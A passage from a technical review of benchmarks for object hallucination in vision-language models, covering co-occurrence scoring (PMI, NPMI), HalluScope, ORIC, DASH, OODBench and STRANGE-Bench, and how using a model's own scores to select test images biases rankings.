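| Trackball | 3 | 3 | 0.0015 | 3.91 | 0.38 |

Conditional probability ranks the person second, well ahead of the printer, although of the two only the printer is related to keyboards. Ranking by raw conditional probability therefore selects objects that are common everywhere as well as objects that the scene suggests. A model that wrongly reports a person at an empty desk may have a general tendency to report people, which would produce the same error in a photograph of an empty beach.

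PMI makes the opposite mistake and ranks the trackball first based on three images. NPMI gives the most sensible order here, but it still gives the trackball 0.38, even though 99.85% of images with a keyboard have no trackball. NPMI is also the same in both directions, so the printer and keyboard get a single score of 0.59. In this collection, 60% of images with a printer have a keyboard, but only 15% of images with a keyboard have a printer, so a printer is a much stronger reason to expect a keyboard than the reverse.

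Using two measures together is therefore safer. For example, a builder could keep pairs with an NPMI above 0.3, a conditional probability above 0.1 and at least 30 images containing both objects, which would leave the mouse and the printer. The published test should state the limits the builder used.

The builder can also remove the effect of frequency with a matched control. For the mouse, this could be a teddy bear, which also appears in about 1,800 images but has an NPMI near zero with everything on the desk. The difference between the false positive rates for "mouse" and "teddy bear" on the same photographs estimates how much the scene contributes. POPE's popular sampling is a rough version of this control, but it uses the most common absent objects instead of ones matched in frequency. NPMI can also sort present objects into those in usual and unusual surroundings, which helps to separate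 an object from its context.

### HalluScope: ranking by the whole list of objects

Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026) used PMI to build the HalluScope benchmark, described in *When Prompts Override Vision*. They began with COCO photographs whose captions differed as much as possible from one another, to cover many kinds of scene. One set of 3,000 images uses COCO's object labels. Another set of 3,000 uses labels from Florence-2, an object detector with a much larger vocabulary than COCO's 80 classes.

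A second detector, Grounding DINO, then checked whether each candidate object was in the photograph. An object counted as absent if the detector found no matching region, and as present if it found one with a confidence above 0.6. In uncertain cases, the vision-language model Qwen2-VL-7B classified the object as present or absent, using an enlarged crop and a description of the whole image. Khayatan and colleagues dropped photographs with fewer than three confirmed objects.

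For each remaining photograph, they gave every absent object c a score based on all the present objects s:

score(c) = sum over s of max(PMI(c, s), 0)

The highest-scoring candidate that passed the absence check became the suggested absent object. The present object with the highest PMI to it became the subject of the "yes" question, and a random absent object served as an easy negative. For example, one photograph of a baseball game contained a bat, a belt, sunglasses, a person and a chair. The suggested absent object was a baseball cap, the subject of the "yes" question was the bat, and the easy negative was a statue.

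Adding up the scores uses more of the scene than a single pair does, but it has side effects. Related objects can contribute the same evidence several times. A keyboard, a monitor and a laptop each raise the score for "mouse", even if the laptop adds little information beyond the keyboard. Setting negative values to zero means that no object can lower a candidate's score, so a bathtub in the picture would not reduce the score for "mouse". And since the measure is PMI without normalisation, rare objects such as the trackball can rank highest, especially with a detector that uses many rare names.

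The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the two sets of images. The last column is based on a question that assumes the absent object is there, such as which logo appears on the baseball cap. It gives the share of answers that did not accept this assumption.

| Model | Present | Random absent | Suggested absent | False assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.9 | 89.2 | 58.5 | 5.9 |
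| Qwen2-VL-7B | 93.3 | 96.6 | 85.3 | 58.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.1 | 95.2 | 80.7 | 64.4 |

All three models falsely reported suggested objects about four times as often as random ones. LLaVA's false positive rates were 41.5% for suggested objects and 10.8% for random ones. In Jayakumar and Thilak's POPE test, its rates were much lower, at 12.1% with adversarial sampling and 2.9% with random sampling, but the ratio was also about four. The two tests differ in wording, objects and numerical precision, so the ratio is easier to compare than the rates.

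The older Qwen2-VL did better than Qwen2.5-VL on suggested objects, by 4.6 points. With about 6,000 questions, this difference is too large to be chance, but the comparison is unfair because Qwen2-VL's answers helped determine which objects were labelled absent. When it wrongly detected an object in an uncertain case, that object was labelled present and could not be used as a hard negative. This probably removed some of the questions it would have got wrong.

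Khayatan and colleagues conclude from the high scores in the first two columns that the vision encoders are generally good enough, and that the errors on suggested objects come mainly from learned associations. The scores are weak evidence for the claim about encoders. The present object is the one most closely associated with the suggested one, so it tends to be typical of the scene, and a model could often answer correctly from the scene alone. The scene also makes it easy to rule out a statue at a baseball game. Neither score shows that the encoder's output distinguishes a player with a cap from a player without one. The encoder could also have learned the associations itself, since it too was trained on images in which some objects usually appear together.

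The results for questions with false assumptions show the effect of language more clearly, because only the question changes, not the photograph or the absent object. Qwen2-VL's score fell from 85.3% to 58.0%. Newer models do better on such questions, and a Qwen3-VL model scored 81.6%.

The researchers also trained LLaVA to prefer answers that match the image. In the version that gave more weight to informative examples, accuracy on suggested absent objects rose from 58.5% to 81.3%, but recall fell from 94.9% to 84.3%, so at least some of the gain came from answering "no" more often. The same kind of training did not improve Qwen2-VL's accuracy on suggested objects (85.3% before and 84.8% after).

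### The list of objects

POPE can only use the 80 classes that COCO's annotators looked for. These include a mouse, a keyboard and a laptop but no printer, and a bat but no baseball cap. The limited list excludes many of the objects that a scene most strongly suggests. It also makes the questions easier, because adversarial sampling always takes three objects per photograph and sets no minimum association. For a photograph of a desk, the three may include one strong candidate, such as a mouse, and two objects that nobody would expect there.

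Absence is harder to establish with a longer list of objects. COCO's annotators checked every photograph for all 80 classes, so a missing label is usually good evidence that the object is absent. An open-vocabulary detector doesn't provide the same assurance, and its categories can overlap. In one HalluScope photograph, Grounding DINO gave a shopping bag a score of 0.598 as a "handbag", just below the threshold for counting a handbag as present.

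Li and colleagues tried a version of POPE with labels from SEEM, an automatic segmentation tool. InstructBLIP's accuracy with adversarial sampling fell from 74.4% to 62.5%. They attribute such drops to SEEM's finer categories, but objects that SEEM overlooked would also lower the score.

### Whose associations the counts describe

POPE and HalluScope count how often objects appear together in COCO photographs, whereas CLIP and similar encoders learned from image-text pairs from the web. If keyboards on the web appear mostly in product pictures without a mouse, an encoder may have learned a weaker association between the two than COCO's counts imply. A low false positive rate would then show only that the test used the wrong absent objects for that encoder.

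Li and colleagues point out that most of the models they tested used instruction data based on COCO. The language side of a model could therefore have learned to associate keyboards with mice during that later training, even if the encoder never had. Neither benchmark counts how often objects appear together in an encoder's own training data.

Using captions from the web as a substitute would undercount ordinary things such as mice on desks. A more practical check is to compute NPMI in two or three differently collected sets of labelled photographs and keep only the pairs that score high in all of them. This removes associations that exist only in COCO, though it does not reproduce the encoder's training data.

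### What a list of pairs cannot describe

Even with perfect counts, the score for an absent object depends only on the list of objects in the photograph. A close-up in which a keyboard fills the frame and a wide view of a whole desk may have the same list, and so the same score for "mouse", although only the wide view has an empty space where a mouse would normally be. The score also ignores the type of place unless a listed object indicates it. A keyboard on a shop shelf and a keyboard in an office give "mouse" the same score, though a mouse is much more likely to be beside the one in the office.

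Counting larger groups of objects helps only a little, because there is too little data for each group. COCO's 80 classes form 3,160 pairs but 82,160 groups of three, so most groups of three appear in few photographs or none. The builder can also cover the place where an object might be and ask people whether they would expect it there, but this is slow for thousands of photographs. Another benchmark, ORIC, instead uses CLIP to score absent objects against the whole image.

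## Selecting images with a model's own scores

The CLIP score compares a text with the whole photograph, so it can reflect the scene's layout and the type of place, which lists of labelled objects leave out. MIOH's two CLIP filters keep images where the object is present but the score is low, and images where the object is absent but the score is high. This method needs neither masks nor co-occurrence counts, but it makes the test depend on the errors of one encoder.

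### What the score measures

During training, CLIP had to match each image with its own caption among many others. Lin and colleagues derive what the scores would be if a model did this perfectly. If one of several captions belongs to the image and the rest are random, the probability that caption c is the right one is proportional to P(c | image) / P(c). The model computes this probability from its scores, as exp(score/τ) divided by the sum of the same quantity over all the captions, where τ is a constant. The two can agree for every set of captions only if

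score = τ × ln [P(c | image) / P(c)] + b(image)

The logarithm is PMI, with an image in place of the second object. The term b is the same for every text but can differ between images.

Comparing several objects in one photograph is therefore safer than comparing one object across several photographs. Suppose "mouse" and "keyboard" score 0.21 and 0.25 in one photograph, and 0.23 and 0.31 in another. The mouse's raw score is lower in the first photograph, but it is further behind the keyboard's in the second. Subtracting each photograph's average score over a fixed list of names removes b.

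Real encoders only approximate this result. The result also concerns captions, so a low score may mean only that the mouse plays a minor role in the picture. When the annotations list no mouse, a high score may come from the keyboard, from a black stone shaped like a mouse, or from a real mouse that the annotators overlooked.

### ORIC: unexpected objects and plausible absences

*ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 2,000 questions about whether an object is present in a photograph. It uses 1,000 photographs from COCO's validation set, and the correct answer is yes for half of the questions. The researchers used CLIP to choose the absent objects to ask about and a language model to choose the present ones.

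They chose the present objects in three steps:

1. Add up the area of each class's bounding boxes in a photograph and split the classes at the median area.
2. Give GPT-4o the names of the classes in the larger half, without the photograph, and ask whether each class in the smaller half would be expected there.
3. Choose at random among the classes for which GPT-4o answers no.

For the absent objects, ORIC paired the first photograph with a second whose image vector was as close as possible to it. It then scored the names of absent objects against the second photograph, using the text "an image contains [object]", and kept the highest-scoring names. The pairing makes it harder to answer from the general type of scene. Measured with a large CLIP encoder, the cosine distance between the closest "yes" and "no" photographs for each class averaged 0.14 in ORIC and 0.37 in POPE.

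The idea came from an experiment in which Li, Ling and colleagues took 50 questions from POPE, half of them about objects that were present in the photographs. They kept the photographs but replaced the objects named in the questions by hand. For a photograph of a cow in a field, for example, they changed "truck" to "sheep". GPT-4o and InternVL3-9B had answered all the original questions correctly, but they answered only about 60% and 56% of the new ones correctly. The accuracy of LLaVA-v1.6-13B fell from 98% to 58%, and that of Janus-Pro-7B fell from 96% to 58%.

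With 50 questions, each of the new scores has a standard error of about seven points. The drop is far too large to be chance, but the experiment can't rank the four models or show that they did better than guessing. The experiment also changed more than the context. A sheep looks more like a cow than a truck does, so a wrong "yes" may come from confusing the two animals. In another question, "baseball bat" became "vehicle", which is a much broader category.

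ORIC's selection method strongly affects the CLIP scores of the questions. In the POPE sample, the average score (multiplied by 100) was 24 for present objects and 20 for absent ones. When ORIC's method chose objects for the same photographs, the averages were 21 for present objects and 24 for absent ones. Testing CLIP itself on such questions with a single score threshold would probably give a result below chance, mostly because of how the questions were selected.

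InternVL3-9B did best of the 18 vision-language models on the full benchmark, answering 77.0% of questions correctly, compared with 88.7% on POPE. GPT-4o scored 75.6% on the full benchmark and 86.8% on POPE. These models date from 2024 and 2025. To measure the effect of each selection method separately, Li, Ling and colleagues also replaced one at a time with random choice, with the results shown as percentages in the table.

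| Model | Recall, random objects | Recall, unexpected objects | False positives, random objects | False positives, chosen by CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.9 | 79.6 | 14.3 | 28.4 |
| InternVL3-9B | 80.9 | 68.8 | 2.2 | 18.3 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 88.1 | 82.0 | 11.3 | 32.6 |
| Emu3-Chat | 67.3 | 48.8 | 2.7 | 18.8 |
| Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro (detector) | 95.5 | 91.6 | 14.5 | 47.0 |

Selecting images with CLIP's scores raised every model's false positive rate by at least 14 points. The rate rose by 16 points even for Emu3, which has no separate vision encoder, so the difficulty isn't limited to models that contain CLIP.

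The fall in recall is harder to interpret because ORIC's positives are both unexpected and drawn from the smaller half of the objects in each photograph. If the random positives included larger objects, part of the fall is due to size. Li, Ling and colleagues compared recall on ORIC and POPE within three size bands and found it lower on ORIC in every band, by 13.5 points on average. They conclude that context is the main cause.

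This is reasonable evidence that context matters, but the size bands are wide. The middle one runs from 24² to 96² pixels, a sixteenfold range in area, so ORIC's objects could still be smaller than POPE's within it. Size also has a large effect within ORIC, where InternVL3 found 86.5% of large objects and 63.6% of small ones, a gap of 23 points compared with 14 on POPE. A better control was already available among the smaller half of the objects in each photograph. Matching the unexpected objects by size to those that GPT-4o considered expected would have isolated the effect of context.

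### DASH: searching the web for errors

CLIP scores only predict which images will be hard. *DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) instead searched directly for images on which a vision-language model outputs yes when asked whether an object is present, but an object detector doesn't find that object. The search covered 380 kinds of object in ReLAION-5B, a collection of billions of web images. *DASH* ran the search separately for PaliGemma and for two versions of LLaVA-NeXT, one with the language model Vicuna and one with Mistral.

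The search works as follows:

1. A language model writes 50 descriptions of scenes that might suggest the object but do not contain it.
2. DASH-LLM, the simpler version, uses the descriptions as search queries. DASH-OPT turns each one into a generated picture and adjusts it over 25 steps, then uses the picture as the query.
3. For each query, the program retrieves the 20 real images with the most similar CLIP vectors.
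4. It keeps an image if the vision-language model outputs yes and the detector's confidence that the object is there is below 0.1.
5. It retrieves 50 similar images for each one it kept, filters them in the same way, removes near-copies and groups the rest into clusters.

The adjustment in DASH-OPT minimises

loss = −ln P("yes") − ln (1 − detector's confidence)

The first term makes the model more likely to output yes, and the second keeps the generator from simply drawing the object.

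| Model searched | Images, DASH-LLM | Clusters, DASH-LLM | Images, DASH-OPT | Clusters, DASH-OPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma | 99,300 | 1,892 | 221,700 | 3,895 |
| LLaVA-NeXT Vicuna | 162,400 | 3,632 | 252,000 | 4,632 |
| LLaVA-NeXT Mistral | 78,500 | 2,001 | 133,800 | 3,229 |

People checked ten of PaliGemma's DASH-OPT images for each object and found that 5.2% of the images did contain the object. Errors were easiest to find for rare objects.

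Some of the clusters are hard negatives in the usual sense, such as mountainsides for "ptarmigan", a bird that lives there. In others, the scene does little to suggest the object. PaliGemma output "yes" for "leopard" on pictures of beads, for "sausage" on baobab trees and for "apple" on colourful rubber boots. Counting which objects appear together would not have found these images. The errors are real, but a model's score on such images doesn't measure how much it relies on context.

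Augustin and colleagues also tried the reverse search, for visible objects that a model misses. They found some clusters, but the detector was less reliable at this task, and they consider this search only a proof of concept.

Many of the errors also occurred in other models. The table shows how often each model wrongly output yes, averaged over the sets of images, and its recall on ordinary photographs of the objects.

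| Model | False yes on DASH images | Recall on ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Prismatic with CLIP encoder | 60% | 83% |
| Prismatic with SigLIP encoder | 43% | 77% |
| LLaVA-NeXT Llama | 31% | 81% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 19% | 85% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 18% | 85% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 11% | 80% |

The two Prismatic models have the same language model, so the 17-point difference between them comes from the encoder. The SigLIP version's recall was also six points lower, so part of the difference reflects its lower tendency to output yes.

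Augustin and colleagues built a smaller test, DASH-B, from the images that also produced a false yes from both Qwen2-VL-72B and Llama 3.2. They kept only the images in which two people confirmed that the object was absent, which left 1,341 images for 70 objects. They then added the same number of photographs in which the object is clearly visible, so DASH-B combines hard negatives with easy positives.

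| Model | Accuracy on POPE | False positives on DASH-B | Recall on DASH-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT Vicuna (used in the search) | 87.6% | 89.6% | 96.9% |
| PaliGemma-3B (used in the search) | 87.2% | 73.6% | 97.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT Mistral (used in the search) | 88.0% | 69.9% | 93.4% |
| Ovis2-2B | 89.4% | 72.7% | 96.1% |
| Ovis2-8B | 94.9% | 55.2% | 98.0% |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 90.6% | 42.7% | 97.8% |
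| GPT-4o-mini | 84.2% | 23.0% | 95.7% |

Models with similar scores on POPE score differently on DASH-B, and some rankings reverse. GPT-4o-mini had the lowest POPE accuracy in the table but by far the fewest false positives on DASH-B.

The DASH-B results leave out Qwen2-VL-72B and Llama 3.2 because the way the benchmark was built guarantees them a 100% false positive rate. In the transfer test, they had been the two models least likely to answer yes falsely. A reader who ran them on DASH-B without knowing how it was built would conclude that they were the worst.

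### OODBench: low scores from two models

OODBench selects only objects that are present in the image. To build it, Lin and colleagues scored labelled objects in everyday photographs and street scenes with CLIP and BLIP-2, two models that measure how well an image and a text match. An object became a candidate if its score was below 0.05 or if another class scored higher. Objects that met either criterion with both models went into a harder subset, and objects that did so with only one model went into an easier subset.

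As written, the second condition would flag all but one of the objects in every photograph. However, in one trial, lowering the threshold from 0.05 to 0.005 cut the harder subset from 9,882 questions to 4,274. The threshold could hardly have such a large effect if the second condition applied as written, so Lin and colleagues probably used it more narrowly.

Recall fell sharply on the selected objects. GPT-4o's recall was 95.7% on ordinary pairs, 76.3% on the easier subset and 71.0% on the harder one. LLaVA-NeXT-8B's recall was 84.3%, 45.4% and 41.5%, respectively.

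Lin and colleagues repeated the selection on COCO with other pairs of models to test how much it matters which models select the images. The table gives the accuracy of four models in percent.

| Model tested | CLIP and BLIP-2 | BLIP-2 and GroupViT | GroupViT and LiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 78.7 | 79.9 | 80.2 |
| GPT-4o | 73.7 | 73.7 | 75.9 |
| Gemini | 67.0 | 66.7 | 67.0 |
| InternVL2-8B | 66.2 | 67.1 | 68.2 |

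No score changed by more than 2.2 points, and only the two lowest-scoring models, which were about a point apart, swapped ranks. This is encouraging, but the selecting models are fairly similar. Lin and colleagues argue that GroupViT and LiT learn the same kind of score as CLIP.

Lin and colleagues also varied the number of selecting models from one to four. The tested models generally scored highest on the set chosen by one model and lowest on the set chosen by two. Lin and colleagues chose two, reasoning that the resulting set best matched the weaknesses of large models. This reasoning is doubtful because it favors the design under which the tested models do worst. They also added the selecting models in a fixed order, so the effect of using a third model can't be separated from the effect of that particular model.

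A more revealing comparison used a second hard set from the same COCO photographs. Lin and colleagues adapted the idea of hard example mining and ran a detector, YOLOv8, over the images. They gave every detected box the score

hardness = (1 − p)² × (−ln p)

where p is the detector's confidence in its own best guess, and kept the highest-scoring boxes of each class. The published algorithm doesn't compare the guess with COCO's label, so it finds boxes about which the detector is uncertain, whether or not it is wrong. The table gives accuracy in percent.

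| Model | Ordinary pairs | Harder OODBench subset | Set mined with the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 91.9 | 66.8 | 85.9 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 97.0 | 79.7 | 85.4 |
| InternVL2-8B | 92.8 | 65.2 | 85.1 |
| GPT-4o | 93.3 | 70.5 | 82.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 89.5 | 77.7 | 72.9 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 97.0 | 82.0 | 72.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 95.9 | 78.3 | 64.3 |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 92.7 | 76.6 | 62.2 |
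| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 89.9 | 74.5 | 56.7 |

The mined set contains only 206 of the OODBench subset's items, about 4%. Across the nine models, the drops on the two sets correlate at −0.65, although with so few models this could be chance (p = 0.059). The three models with the lowest scores on the OODBench subset are among the top four on the mined set.

Lin and colleagues conclude that their images lie outside what the models learned in training, while the mined ones are merely hard. A simpler explanation fits the results equally well: each selecting model picks out its own kind of difficulty. For instance, a detector is often uncertain about small boxes, so images chosen for that uncertainty would favour models that process images in more detail. Either way, describing a test as "hard images from COCO" is incomplete unless the builder also names the model that selected them.

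### How selection changes a ranking

An invented example shows the basic problem. Three encoders, A, B and C, each answer 800 of 1,000 presence questions correctly. Of the 200 questions A gets wrong, B also misses 100 and C also misses 40, the number expected if A's and C's errors were unrelated. Someone then builds a test from the 200 questions A got wrong.

| Encoder | All 1,000 questions | Test made from A's errors |
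|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0% |
| B | 80% | 50% |
| C | 80% | 80% |

The three encoders are equally good, but the new test ranks them by how much they differ from A. A test made from B's errors would give B 0% and A 50%. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (2026) calls it circular analysis to score models on items chosen with their own outputs.

Selecting by scores rather than outright errors produces a milder form of the same bias. An image's CLIP score depends partly on things that make the mouse hard for any encoder and partly on CLIP's own quirks. The lowest scores tend to combine both. If r is the correlation between CLIP's scores and another encoder's over the same photographs, and the relation is linear, then

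other encoder's average deviation = r × CLIP's deviation

Suppose CLIP's scores on the chosen photographs average two standard deviations below its overall mean. An unrelated encoder whose scores correlate with CLIP's at r = 0.6 will average 1.2 standard deviations below its own mean, while a close relative of CLIP with r = 0.9 will average 1.8 below. CLIP and its relatives will therefore look worse than they are.

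Some of the selected errors depend on how the question is worded. Augustin and colleagues repeated DASH's questions in eleven wordings. The two LLaVA-NeXT models output yes again about 80% of the time, and PaliGemma about 72%. PaliGemma's rate was only about 31% with "Is [object] in the image?", a form it was trained on.

Using CLIP-selected images to rank encoders risks biasing the ranking when some of the encoders are versions of CLIP. The bias should be strongest when the test uses the pooled embedding, which produced the selection scores. Vision-language models usually use the patch tokens instead.

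The limited evidence for vision-language models doesn't show a large penalty for using CLIP's encoder. On OODBench, LLaVA-NeXT, which uses that encoder, had 43 points lower recall on the harder subset than on ordinary pairs. The drop was 44 points for DeepSeek-VL, which doesn't use CLIP. This comparison is weak because their language models also differ.

DASH provides a better test of whether the selecting model's encoder matters, because it includes both a SigLIP and a CLIP version of Prismatic. If it does, images selected with PaliGemma, which uses SigLIP, should be especially hard for the SigLIP version. But that version output a false yes less often than the CLIP version, by 15 to 16 points. On the images selected with LLaVA-NeXT, which uses CLIP, the gap was 16 to 21 points. The selecting model's encoder therefore seems to have had a small effect at most. However, every search also used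 CLIP to retrieve images, which may have made all the sets harder for CLIP.

### Evidence from tests of language models

The most direct study of this bias concerns text. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered four language benchmarks with AFLite. AFLite represents each question by a selecting model's vectors, trains many simple classifiers on random subsets, removes the questions that most of the classifiers get right, and repeats until few easy questions remain. They ran AFLite with each of 18 selecting models and tested all 18 on each filtered set.

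Filtering with a stronger model produced a harder test set. On MNLI, where a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored 80% to 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing. The models' ranking also changed depending on which model was used to filter.

Part of this instability is probably noise, because a few questions can change a model's rank when all the scores lie within ten points. But noise should move models up as well as down. When Phang and colleagues filtered a set with the same pretrained model they were testing, that model usually fell several places in the ranking. No model rose, and the only ones that didn't fall were the weakest, which were already at the bottom.

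They found a similar pattern in ANLI, a benchmark of questions that people wrote to make a particular model answer wrongly. RoBERTa-large scored clearly below chance on the second and third rounds, in which it was the target.

The filtered sets also contained more questions on which human annotators had disagreed. Choosing questions that a model gets wrong therefore also tends to select doubtful labels, whichever model is used.

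These were text classifiers from 2018 to 2021, trained further on each task, so the size of the effect may differ for vision encoders. But the mechanism doesn't depend on text, and there seems to be no equally thorough study for images.

### Reducing the bias

Phang and colleagues suggest combining several selecting models. How much this helps depends on how the builder combines them. Keeping only the images that every selecting model gets wrong makes the problem worse, because all of those models then score zero, as Qwen2-VL-72B and Llama 3.2 did on DASH-B.

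Averaging the scores works better. Suppose the builder standardises the scores of four encoders, averages them and keeps photographs whose average score is two standard deviations below the mean. If every pair among these four and an outside encoder has a correlation of 0.6, each selecting encoder will score the kept photographs about 1.7 standard deviations below its own mean, and the outside encoder about 1.4 below its own. With one selecting encoder, the figures were 2.0 and 1.2, so averaging shrinks the unfair gap from 0.8 to about 0.2.

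This requires the selecting models to differ from one another. If the four models correlate at 0.9 with each other and at 0.6 with the outside encoder, the gap is still about 0.7. Four versions of CLIP are therefore hardly better than one. A more useful group might include CLIP, a probe on DINOv3 and an object detector.

Another option is to leave the selecting models out of the ranking. The ranking is then fair only if none of the remaining models closely resembles a selecting model in architecture or training data. This option also excludes CLIP, which is awkward for a test of vision encoders. To keep CLIP in the comparison, a builder can make separate image sets with different selecting models and compare any two encoders only on sets selected without using either of them.

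One way to check for the bias afterwards is to build a second test set with different models and compare the results. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025), which uses language models to create tests of code security, describes 40 further tasks made with an entirely different group of models. The rank correlation between the results on the two sets was above 0.9, and models that had helped create a set showed no systematic advantage on it over models that had helped with neither. The same check would work for CLIP-selected images, but this result is little evidence about them, because the language models wrote tasks and did not select items by any model's errors.

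*JMedEthicBench* (2026), a medical safety test in Japanese, compares 15 models from the families that filtered its questions with three general-purpose models from outside the process. Every test that uses model scores for selection should report results with and without the selecting model's family, since this takes almost no extra work. It doesn't correct the ranking, though. If CLIP-based encoders do worse than the others, they may be weaker, or the selection may have worked against them. To find out which, the builder also needs the encoders' scores on a random sample from the same pool of photographs.

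Selecting by image properties alone, such as tokens per side, occlusion ratio or normalised PMI, does not require a selecting model. However, more of the selected images are easy, so the test needs more images. It also covers only the kinds of difficulty that the builder thought of, and a builder would be unlikely to think of testing "leopard" on beads.

The builder can combine the two approaches by using a model's errors to identify a kind of difficulty, then collecting new images of that kind without running any model on them. For example, after finding that PaliGemma reports leopards in pictures of beads, the builder could collect 200 photographs of beads from another source and confirm by eye that none contains a leopard. If PaliGemma reported a leopard in 40% of them, selection would not have inflated that figure, and the builder could use the same images to compare PaliGemma fairly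 with every other encoder.

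## Separating the object from its surroundings

Hard photographs usually differ from ordinary ones in several ways. A mouse on a bathroom shelf may be smaller, darker or further from the centre than a mouse beside a keyboard, so if a model misses it, the unusual surroundings aren't necessarily the reason. Two test designs can isolate the effect of the surroundings. The first keeps the class of object and changes the objects around it, for example by comparing mice beside keyboards with mice beside toothbrushes. The second keeps the scene and removes or replaces the object, so that the same desk appears with and without its mouse.

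### Usual and unusual companions in real photographs

In *Stranger Things*, Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026) applied the first design to five families of models. They measured the typicality gap, which is the score for an object among objects it usually appears with minus the score among unusual ones.

They calculated NPMI for every pair of COCO's 80 classes from 117,266 training photographs. For each class, the 20% of other classes with the highest NPMI counted as usual companions, and the 20% with the lowest counted as unusual. A validation photograph of a dog, for example, went into the typical group if it contained at least one usual companion of dogs and no unusual ones, and into the atypical group if it contained at least one unusual companion and no usual ones. Companions from the middle 60% could appear in either group.

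This produced 3,501 typical photographs but only 389 atypical ones. Gairola and colleagues reduced the typical group to 465 by roughly matching the number of photographs for each class. Sixteen classes had no atypical photographs and were excluded, and 28 of the remaining 64 had fewer than three.

The gaps on these photographs ranged from 5.4 points for the object detector Co-DINO with a large Swin encoder to 11.0 points for OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. The table also gives the average gap on the generated scenes described below.

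| Model | Score | Gap, photographs | Gap, generated scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-DINO, ResNet-50, standard training | Average precision | 9.2 | 6.3 |
| Grounding DINO | Average precision | 6.3 | 2.4 |
| DINOv3 ViT-B, linear probe | F1 | 8.6 | 23.9 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | Mean average precision | 9.5 | 10.8 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | Mean average precision | 11.0 | 14.7 |

The families use different scores, so a larger gap for CLIP than for Grounding DINO does not mean CLIP relies more on context. The detectors' scores also cover all the labelled objects in a photograph, so they do not measure recall on the dog alone.

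A more serious problem is that Gairola and colleagues report matching the two groups of photographs only by number per class, not by object size or occlusion. Dogs with frisbees are often in the open, while a dog photographed with a spoon may be half under a kitchen table. Some of the gap could therefore come from the table hiding the dog rather than from the spoon.

The results for other definitions of "usual" and "unusual" add to this doubt. If companions caused the whole gap, it should grow as the definitions become stricter. For Co-DINO with standard training, the gap was 9.2 points between the most and least typical halves of the companions, 3.9 between the top and bottom 30%, 9.2 between the top and bottom 20%, and 4.9 between the top and bottom 10%. The gap was positive every time, but its size seems to depend heavily on which few photographs are in each group.

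Gairola and colleagues also regrouped the COCO photographs using NPMI computed from a different dataset, Objects365. The gap shrank by 0.5 to 3.9 points but remained positive for every model they tested. The gap is therefore unlikely to be only an artifact of COCO's counts, but the regrouping doesn't control for object size or occlusion either.

### Generated scenes with chosen companions

Real photographs cannot provide every combination of objects. Of the possible pairs of COCO classes, 15.5% never appear together in the training photographs and 49.1% never do in the much smaller validation set. Gairola and colleagues therefore generated STRANGE-Bench, which has 5,523 scenes in 17 tiers. Each scene has a main object and up to five other objects.

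| Tiers | Companions |
|---|---|
| 2 | None, with a natural or an unusual background |
| 8 | One to four, either usual or unusual |
| 1 | One or two that never appear with the main object in COCO's training photographs |
| 2 | Five, either usual or unusual |
| 2 | One, either usual or unusual, with a small main object |
| 2 | Three or four, with no two objects in the scene ever appearing together in COCO's training photographs |

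The rule for the third row has exceptions for classes such as "person", which appear with almost everything. For these, the program used the classes that appeared with them least often.

A language model plans each scene's layout and writes a caption, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large generates the image. SAM 3, a segmentation model, then checks for each intended object, and the program allows up to three attempts to get them all. Grounding DINO rejects scenes with extra or duplicate objects, and SAM 3 and another detector, OWLv2, check the remaining scenes. Only 44.6% of the scenes passed.

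This set controls size and position much better than the photographs do. The median area of an object's box differs by less than 0.7% of the image area between usual and unusual scenes with the same number of companions, and the average position hardly differs. The captions also specify that every object should be fully visible. However, selection may partly explain Grounding DINO's small gap of 2.4 points, because the builders used it to reject scenes and then tested it on the rest.

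The next table shows how adding companions affects the F1 scores of a DINOv3 classifier whose encoder Gairola and colleagues had trained further on COCO. The scores are in percent and cover all the objects in a scene. The last two columns show the same classifier after training with pasted objects, which is explained in the retraining section below.

| Companions | Usual, standard training | Unusual, standard training | Unusual, random pasting | Unusual, pasting that favours rare pairs |
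|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 96.7 | 97.3 |
| 1 | 91.0 | 79.2 | 96.4 | 97.2 |
| 2 | 89.2 | 64.2 | 94.0 | 95.5 |
| 3 | 88.3 | 54.0 | 93.6 | 94.6 |
| 4 | 88.6 | 48.0 | 91.4 | 92.6 |

With standard training, usual companions barely changed the score but four unusual ones almost halved it, so the gap in these scenes comes from unusual companions lowering the score. For the linear probe on the original, frozen DINOv3 encoder, an unusual background alone produced a gap of 10.8 points, which rose to 37.2 with four companions. The gaps for CLIP and OpenCLIP also grew with each added companion. LLaVA-OneVision, the vision-language model in the comparison, had smaller gaps that did not grow this way.

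### Are the generated pictures to blame?

Image generators also learn from ordinary photographs, so they might draw a giraffe badly when the caption puts it beside a toaster. Gairola and colleagues used human raters to test this on an earlier version of the benchmark, which had fewer automatic checks.

In one test, people listed everything they could identify in 100 scenes with a single object and 100 scenes where the main object appeared with companions it never has in COCO. They named the main object in 98.3% of the first group and 97.3% of the second. The DINOv3 classifier's recall on the same scenes fell from 98.0% to 67.0%. The second group also had more objects per scene, but this probably explains little of the drop, since one or two usual companions hardly affected the classifier's F1.

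In another test, raters judged 330 scenes on whether they were realistic, whether the main object was identifiable, whether the boxes were accurate, and whether any objects were unlabelled. Pass rates for usual and unusual scenes with the same number of companions differed by 2.2 points on average. Gairola and colleagues excluded one of the four raters, who had passed every scene on three of the four criteria.

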